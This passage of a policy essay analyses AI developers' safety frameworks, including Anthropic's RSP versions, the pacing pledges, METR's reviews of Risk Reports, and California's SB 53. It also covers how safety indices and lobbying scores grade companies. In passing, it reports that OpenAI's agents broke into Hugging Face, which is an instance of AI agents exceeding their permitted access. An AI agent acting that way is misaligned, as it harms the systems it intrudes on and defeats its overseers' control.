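Signatories to the Seoul text also commit, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below a set threshold. But each company sets the thresholds in its own framework. If a company never states what level of risk would be intolerable, nobody can show that it exceeded it.

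### Pledges to pause development

Some companies made similar promises in their own frameworks, and Anthropic's is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place before its models reached a given degree of capability. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to stop training.

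PC Gamer quotes the original clause, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 includes a log of earlier changes. Williams and Freund traced the exceptions, which changed as much as the pledge did.

| Version | Pledge | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Sept 2023) | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
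| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | "Not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | A rival had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | No general pledge; of its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead, or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs |

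Anthropic had therefore widened the exception well before 2026, and the pledge it dropped was already conditional. The more important change in version 3.0 is that doubt about rivals now tends to remove Anthropic's duty instead of leaving it in place. Under version 2.0, the stronger safeguards applied unless a rival's conduct released Anthropic from them. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

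Parts of the policy stayed firm or became firmer. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it was better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. But the old policy had required protection against theft by states for more capable models, and the new one turned this into a recommendation to the industry.

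Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high either. It also cited an anti-regulatory climate in Washington and the need for safeguards that no single company could achieve alone. The think tank RAND had judged its own highest security level "currently not possible".

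The policy's main argument is that, under competition, a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Williams and Freund add a less obvious reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

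According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. It seems more accurate to say that Anthropic revised them in advance. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, and the published accounts of the change do not identify a model that the earlier text would have barred. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the safeguards required at ASL-3, a level the policy had defined in detail.

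The critics still have a good point. A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are pressing hard, because pausing is easier at other times, and Anthropic cited exactly that pressure when it withdrew the pledge. Williams and Freund also fault the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding, but they came to support the new version anyway. They thought Anthropic's alternatives were to pause and fall behind or to use its escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. That may be a fair account of the choices Anthropic had in 2026, but people who had trusted the company because of the old pledge still lost something when it was withdrawn.

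The policy has kept changing, so any claim about what it requires needs a version number. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic was on version 3.4, which kept the appendix on competitors.

### The same change at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment.

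The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has retreated from its own. It gives less detail on these two, and notes that some of the four companies cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. "Voided" is therefore a critic's description, and readers should compare the old and new texts before repeating it.

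One of those reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat may encourage other developers to follow, but it can't explain OpenAI's change, which came ten months earlier.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements all depend on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical terms that others can verify. No company offered to go first. They also did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so these statements are among the promises that nobody can test.

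OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down on their own when they saw a reason to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Fortune (2026) described temporary changes of pace at Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards nonprofit, told the magazine these were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A company can end an ad hoc pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no earlier promise to check the pause against.

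### The pacing announcements of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. It still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Nobody outside the company could check whether it kept that promise, because the promise depends only on what Anthropic believes.

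The most concrete step was Anthropic's delay of pretraining for its next model. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company said it had put off this first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It said no incident had prompted the decision. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

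Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

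Both could be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival by waiting six weeks. But its other research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can presumably use whatever the company has learned since November, so the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The arrival date also doesn't show whether the delay served its stated purpose. An outsider would need to know what standard of security and alignment the model had to meet before training began, and the announcement of the delay did not specify one.

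Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps doing it, because the wait recurs with each new model. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the resulting delay to superintelligence at 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. The effect is modest in both because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

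Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost lost for words. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times what Anthropic has adopted. The promise is unusually specific, though, and an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal logs could check whether it was kept, subject to some argument over which models advance the frontier. Its main weakness is that Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment" and can end it.

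In an OpenAI proposal made the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to AI's capabilities and go past each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

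Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could game it. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and could make it much more capable without breaching the limit.

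OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet contain a commitment that could be kept or broken. It would become testable once the companies agreed on a number, a body of text to measure it on and an outside party to measure it. Kaplan's figures are a useful start on choosing the text, since companies can't compare perplexities unless they know what text the models were predicting.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that skips outside testing can say it was not appropriate. The promise about alerts is easier to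 check, because if an incident later became public, it would show whether the company had warned the others. The Paris Call largely repeats two faults of the earlier White House commitments, which had vague wording and no means of checking performance.

### What an outside reviewer added

In November 2026, METR published a comparison that required non-public information. Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August Risk Report and other internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

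Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy treats a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Once a Risk Report covers such a model, Anthropic must obtain an external review if it has heavily redacted the public version of the report, and the promises about competitors can also take effect.

In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two"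 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

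Anthropic's public sentence understated the acceleration by leaving out a doubt that the company had acknowledged in private, though the sentence was not false. The policy promises Risk Reports that are "direct, candid, and informative". That promise is too vague to test on its own, but it became testable because someone could read both the public and private versions. On this point, the public report did not meet the promise.

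METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably do so at another. But the public can see only a minority of the best evidence for METR's conclusions. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

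An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed to be published can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one. The November terms were better because METR could at least reveal that evidence was missing. In both cases, Anthropic chose to invite the reviewer.

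### How a law makes a framework enforceable

Under a purely voluntary framework, the penalty for breaking a promise is bad publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a legal one. It works roughly like this:

1. A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework that covers a list of subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights.
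2. It must then comply with that framework, so its promises about its own conduct become duties under state law.
3. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
4. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about the catastrophic risks of its models, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
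5. If it breaks one of these rules, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring such a case.

Suppose a company writes that it will finish testing every new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it. If it releases a model untested, the attorney general needs to prove only what the company wrote and when it released the model. For the smallest developer covered, with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. A finding that the developer broke the law might hurt it more than the fine.

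SB 53 punishes a developer that breaks its framework but lets it weaken the framework beforehand, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. A change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026 would probably be lawful, and the same is likely true in New York, whose law follows SB 53's wording. The yearly audits in Illinois should make breaches easier to discover but won't stop a company from weakening its commitments.

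The state may enforce a different document from the one a company is best known for. Anthropic says its public documentation, which includes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, addresses the requirements of California, New York and the EU. It describes its better-known policy as voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" there in the plain sense, not as SB 53 defines it. An assessor who wants to know what California could enforce should therefore start with the compliance framework. The better-known policy and the Risk Reports may still matter in court, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the framework.

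Enforcement also gives lawyers a reason to remove detail. The company in the example could write that it "assesses relevant biological risks as appropriate before deployment". This wording would still cover the subject the law lists, but the attorney general would have to prove what was appropriate. A competitor that kept precise wording would face more legal risk for the same conduct. SB 53 does little to prevent this because it specifies the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the developer. A legislature could reduce the incentive by setting some minimum tests, or by having auditors judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

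There is little evidence so far that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that companies rarely gave quantitative thresholds, but it had found the same weakness in editions published before SB 53 took effect. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic did replace lists of required controls for future models with a call for "strong arguments" that the models are safe, which would be harder to enforce. It said the lists had proved "overly rigid", and it made the change in its voluntary policy, where the legal incentive to be vague is weaker. A better test would be to count how often a phrase such as "as appropriate" replaces a number or a deadline in successive versions of the compliance frameworks.

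## Putting the three records side by side: a worked assessment

Few people have time to read a company's research, its old policy documents and its letters to legislators, so several organisations publish a single grade for each company. The best known of these for AI is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June.

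The institute's staff compile evidence sheets from company documents, press reports, test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, read the sheets for the domains they know best and give each company a letter grade for each domain. The institute averages these grades into domain scores, then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

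| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- |

One of the index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The reviewers thought these companies' leaders sounded more reassuring than the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation justified. At Google, they contrasted the public statements of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with a parent company they called "largely uncooperative on policy". The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy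 positions with their safety commitments.

This finding is about consistency, so a company can avoid it by opposing regulation openly. The reviewers described Meta's stance on safety regulation as adversarial, but they did not include Meta among the three companies or advise it to change its policy positions.

### The index's evidence on lobbying

Policy engagement is one of the 37 indicators. Its evidence sheet lists what each company did about the main state and European laws. The sheet is a useful starting point, but it has gaps and inconsistencies that matter for a comparison.

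The sheet mentions Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First Action and lists the Brockmans' network under OpenAI. It leaves out Meta's $65 million for state super PACs, although Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported it in February, more than three months before the cut-off. A reviewer who relied on the sheet would miss the largest sum any of these companies had put into election politics.

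The sheet also treats trade associations unevenly. It says Meta "opposed" New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, but under Google it mentions only opposition from industry groups "with ties to Google". An earlier version, the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), shows that those groups included Tech:NYC and CCIA. Both associations represent both companies, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). The sheet therefore presents the same opposition as Meta's own act but only links it to Google. It treats the companies more evenly on SB 315, Illinois's audit law, reporting under each that CCIA, to which both belong, opposed the bill.

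On SB 53, the sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance", but elsewhere in the index the reviewers criticise the company for opposing the bill. They may have relied on OpenAI's letter to Newsom, which the sheet quotes under a different heading.

### How much policy engagement counts

Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall grade. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the ten counted equally, policy engagement would make up 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60 of the grade.

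If a company went from opposing every safety law to championing them, and its grade on this indicator went from F to A, its overall score would rise by 4.0 × 1/60, or about 0.07. OpenAI would go from 2.28 to 2.35 at most, still well behind Anthropic.

This calculation shows the scale of the effect but does not reconstruct the index. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole and weight the indicators as they choose, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. They may well give policy engagement more than a tenth of the weight, because the grading scale for this domain describes each grade in terms of disclosure, cooperation with outsiders and stance on regulation. If policy engagement made up a third of the domain, the same move from F to A would add 0.22, still less than the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

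If the ten indicators were weighted equally, a company's entire legislative record would also count no more than whether it answered the institute's own survey. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

The domain grades suggest that disclosure mattered more to the reviewers than politics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B-, even though the index describes them as more hostile to safety regulation than Anthropic. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a company's position on regulation from its overall grade. The top four companies happen to rank in order of their support for safety laws, but xAI received an F even though its owner had endorsed SB 1047.

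Politics also gets a small weight outside AI. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's benchmark of oil and gas companies, the *Policy engagement* module has three indicators on climate lobbying, which together make up 5% of the performance assessment.

### Objections to the index

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an advocate. It calls the index impartial but also says it is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the results.

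This probably affects how strictly the reviewers grade more than how they rank the companies, since every company faces the same panel. It can affect the ranking too, because one indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has called such warnings "distraction tactics", and that opinion counts against his company. But the institute publishes its evidence sheets and the companies' survey answers, so a sceptic can regrade the companies from the same material.

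Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which businesses can download and fit with whatever safety controls their own use requires. It also argued that letting a few firms decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do little to prevent this. But this is one of nine indicators in its domain, so with equal weighting, raising Mistral's grade on it from F to A would also add only about 0.07 to its overall score. Mistral would still be last, with 0.40. Publishing weights also doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral has published neither. Z.ai and Alibaba, which release the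 weights of many of their models, both scored more than twice as high.

A more serious limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

Assessors of climate policy have had longer to deal with companies that support a cause in general and resist particular laws. InfluenceMap, a think tank founded in 2015, scores over 1,000 companies and about 330 industry associations on their lobbying. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

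1. Staff collect public evidence, such as responses to government consultations, executives' statements, press reports and documents released under freedom of information laws.
2. They sort it by subject. Some subjects are high-level, such as whether climate regulation is needed at all, and others are specific, such as carbon taxes or emissions trading.
3. They score each item from −2 for opposing a policy to +2 for strongly supporting it.
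4. They combine the items into an Organization Score from 0 to 100. Specific policies count for more than high-level statements, and recent evidence counts for more than old evidence.
5. They score industry associations in the same way and work out a separate Relationship Score for each company from the associations it belongs to. An association counts for more if the company sits on its board, and for less if the company has publicly disagreed with it.

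InfluenceMap then combines the two scores into a letter grade, but it also publishes them separately, so readers can see whether a company itself lobbies against climate policy or belongs to associations that do.

Under the scoring, a company gets −1 if it claims to back a policy but attaches conditions that would seriously weaken it. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom would score −1 by this rule.

InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* page explains that the scoring system excludes a company's own emissions because other organisations measure those. If staff find no evidence on a subject, they leave it unscored and spread its weight over the rest, so a company's silence neither raises nor lowers its score. InfluenceMap separately rates how accurately companies describe their own lobbying. Under the *Corporate Lobbying Reviews Methodology* (2024), a company gets the lowest rating if its account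 of its lobbying consists only of "top-line" climate statements.

Most of this also applies to AI. An assessor can give more weight to a company's letters on particular provisions than to its chief executive's general calls for regulation, score industry associations separately, and leave safety research out of the lobbying score, as InfluenceMap does with emissions.

The benchmark is harder to transfer to AI. InfluenceMap compares companies' positions with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, or with proposals from governments carrying out the Paris Agreement. AI policy has no scientific body of comparable authority and no comparable treaty. Governments within one country can also take opposing positions, as California and the White House have on state AI laws. An assessor therefore has to choose a benchmark and state it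 openly.

One workable benchmark is whether the company's position on regulation would strengthen or weaken external oversight. However, a company that opposes a badly drafted audit law for good reasons will lose marks under this benchmark.

Lobbying expenditure should stay out of the score. Anthropic spent a record amount in the first quarter of 2026, but at least part of that money went to defending its own business. *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's filing listed Defense Department procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon.

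### A profile of four companies

The profile below has a separate entry for each record and separates indirect lobbying from the positions a company states in its own name. Each entry has a confidence level, which shows how sure an outsider can be that the entry describes what the company did. It is high where the main facts come from the company's own documents or official records, medium where something important is missing or disputed, and low where the entry depends mainly on inference or one critic's account.

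| Company | Research | Commitments | Stated positions | Indirect lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Much-cited safety work; withheld Mythos after testing it (medium) | Dropped its general pause pledge before it applied; kept its ASL-3 safeguards (high) | Endorsed SB 53 and SB 315; opposed the liability shield (high) | Gave $40 million to Public First Action, barred from election use (medium) |
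| OpenAI | Published that Astra was harder to monitor; gave its long-term safety team little compute; dismissed METR's main contact (medium) | May loosen safeguards if a rival lacks them; compute pledge unverifiable (medium) | Opposed SB 1047; sought a substitute for SB 53; endorsed SB 315 (high) | No company funding shown; its policy chief probably helped to found Leading the Future (low) |
| Google DeepMind | Much-cited safety work; published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023 (low) | Publishes a framework; critics say it voided its pause pledge (low) | "Oppose Unless Amended" on SB 1047; accepts yearly audits (medium) | Belongs to associations that opposed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 (low) |
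| Meta | More testing than before; little work on controlling future systems (low) | Fuller framework than before; critics say it retreated on pausing (low) | "Concerns" on SB 1047; refused the EU Code; rejects review before release (high) | Gave $65 million to super PACs opposing lawmakers who favour AI regulation (high) |

Confidence is lowest for Google DeepMind and Meta, partly because former employees, journalists and outside reviewers have examined OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. Several of the research and commitments entries for Google DeepMind and Meta come from the AI Safety Index, so they can't serve as an independent check on it. Google's entry for indirect lobbying is rated low-confidence because it is based only on membership.

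### One score under two sets of weights

Scoring the entries shows how much a combined grade leaves out. The scores below run from 0 to 4, where 2 means a mixed record. For positions and indirect lobbying, they use InfluenceMap's scale with 2 added to each score. All the scores are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably change several by a point.

"Practice" weights give research and commitments 40% each and the two political records 10% each. "Political" weights reverse these percentages. Under the practice weights, for example, OpenAI scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

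| Company | Research | Commitments | Positions | Indirect | Practice weights | Political weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Anthropic comes first and Meta last under both sets of weights, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI change places. With equal weights, those two tie at 1.75.

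The order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI also depends on individual scores. Google DeepMind gets 3 for research because its safety papers are widely cited and it has no documented episode like OpenAI's treatment of its long-term safety team. It might look worse if as many of its former employees had talked to reporters as OpenAI's have. If its research score were 2, its total under the practice weights would fall to 1.8, and OpenAI would be ahead in both columns.

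OpenAI's score of 2 for positions also averages two quite different periods, 2024 and 2026. Giving recent evidence more weight, as InfluenceMap does, would move the score towards 3. Anthropic's lead under the practice weights is only 0.4, so a one-point drop in its research or commitments score would erase it.

A business choosing a supplier may reasonably prefer the practice weights, while a legislator deciding how much to trust a company's testimony may prefer the political weights. Both would learn more from the four separate entries than from either total.

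### Common errors

A company's reputation in one record can affect how an assessor reads another. Someone who admires Anthropic's research may treat its objections to a bill as expert advice and the same objections from Meta as obstruction. The index's uneven treatment of the RAISE Act may be an example, although nothing shows why the entries differ. Different people could score the three records, and whoever scores the policy letters could read them with the companies' names removed.

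Another common error is to reward disclosure over conduct. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the institute's survey. In 2026 Meta answered it and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. But Meta had also published a fuller framework, and the reviewers criticised xAI over sexualised images made with Grok. The survey may therefore have had little effect on the rankings, but readers can't tell from the published scores.

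A developer can be candid about poor practice. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. An assessor should give OpenAI credit for answering and, in a separate entry, mark it down for lacking such a policy.

Support for a weak law can look like support for oversight, as with OpenAI's testimony for SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield. To avoid a related problem, InfluenceMap uses a government's proposal as a benchmark only if corporate lobbying has not substantially changed it. For AI, an assessor can compare the version of a bill that a company endorsed with the version first introduced. Praise for a law that has already passed, such as Meta's for SB 53, should count for less than an endorsement made before the vote.

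The index's sheet records no public stance from xAI on most of the laws it covers, and this silence shows neither agreement nor opposition. Leaving these entries unscored, as InfluenceMap does, is fairer than guessing, but it lets a company raise its average by speaking only about bills it likes. InfluenceMap partly addresses this by withholding an Organization Score from companies that engage very little. Someone assessing AI developers could do the same and also publish, next to each score, the number of provisions on which the company took a position.

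## Testing the reasons companies give for opposing a rule

A lobbying score treats good and bad objections to a law alike. To tell them apart, an assessor has to examine the reasons, roughly as follows:

1. Put the reason in its strongest form, even if the company put it badly.
2. Ask whether people with no stake in the company hold the same view.
3. Work out what else the company would have to accept if it meant what it said.
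4. Check whether the company has acted on that.

Steps 1 and 2 test the argument, while steps 3 and 4 test how seriously the company takes it. A company can make a sound argument and still ignore it whenever it is inconvenient. Nearly every successful objection to a rule also saves the objector money, so the saving alone is very little evidence against the objection. A restaurant owner who complains that two inspectors gave contradictory orders about the same fridge has a financial interest in the complaint but may still be right.

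### Differing state laws

A frontier developer sells the same model in every state and can't easily train a separate one for California. If states impose conflicting duties on development, it has to meet all of them everywhere or leave a market. The strictest state then sets policy for people in other states, who didn't elect its legislators. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, adds that states lack the experts and classified information to judge national security risks. He also warns of "policy creep" as legislatures add clauses.

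People outside the companies make the same case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* says worries about fragmentation are well-founded in practice. Several advocacy groups that want a temporary override of state laws signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), though an assessor would still need to check who funds them. Weinberg disagrees in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He expects several legislatures working in parallel to find ideas that a single regulator would miss, and wants Congress to set only minimum standards.

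The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so alike. Lehane himself praises the three states for aligning, and the patchwork he fears in frontier safety is mostly a prediction.

To find out whether a company minds duplication or strictness, an assessor can ask how it would respond to three federal bills.

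| Federal bill | Company that minds only duplication | Company that minds strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak duties that override state laws | Accepts | Accepts |
| Strict duties that override state laws | Accepts | Opposes |
| Strict duties as a floor, with stricter state laws left standing | Accepts with some regret | Opposes |

Support for the weak bill therefore doesn't show why a company opposes a rule. Opposition to the floor is ambiguous by itself. A floor leaves some duplication because states can add their own requirements, and a company could honestly prefer a single rule. But if the floor is high, few states will have much to add. A company that rejects both strict bills is objecting to how strict they are.

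OpenAI failed this test in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it asked the White House for relief from 781 proposed state bills and offered voluntary data sharing in return. That relief would have removed the bills' duties as well as the duplication among them. Citing 781 bills also exaggerated the problem, because most state bills never become law. CCIA, the trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about 12%.

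By June 2026 OpenAI was much closer to passing this test. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi quotes Shakeel Hashim's summary of the company's proposal for a federal law. The law would make government testing compulsory for the most capable models, add duties like those in the Illinois law and override state laws on the same risks. But the government's testing centre would have no power "to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues had recorded OpenAI as silent on that point. So OpenAI was willing to accept a national rule at least as strict as the Illinois law, but not the kind of federal veto senators were drafting by September.

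In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. A company worried mainly about differing state laws would have little reason to encourage new ones unless it expected them to push Congress to adopt a national standard, which is the aim Lehane gives.

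Anthropic passes this test more easily, because it would accept preemption by a federal law as strong as its own proposal, though this makes its proposal the standard for a good law. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) adds that preemption should reach only the functions the federal law specifically covers, and that complying with that law should not make a developer immune from other claims.

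CCIA's record is less reassuring. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, because it risked fragmentation. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it but warned that "an overly restrictive approach" might invite legal challenge. That sounds like an objection to strict rules, whichever government writes them. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a federal floor, and a clear answer would be more useful than another letter about fragmentation.

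Timing is another check. ARI objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately and permanently, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to set up. A company that objects only to duplication loses nothing if state laws stay in force until the federal duties begin. It should also accept state officials enforcing a single federal rule, which the June draft would have allowed, according to Roll Call. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has seldom overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal standard, so asking for a replacement first is not a radical demand.

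### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

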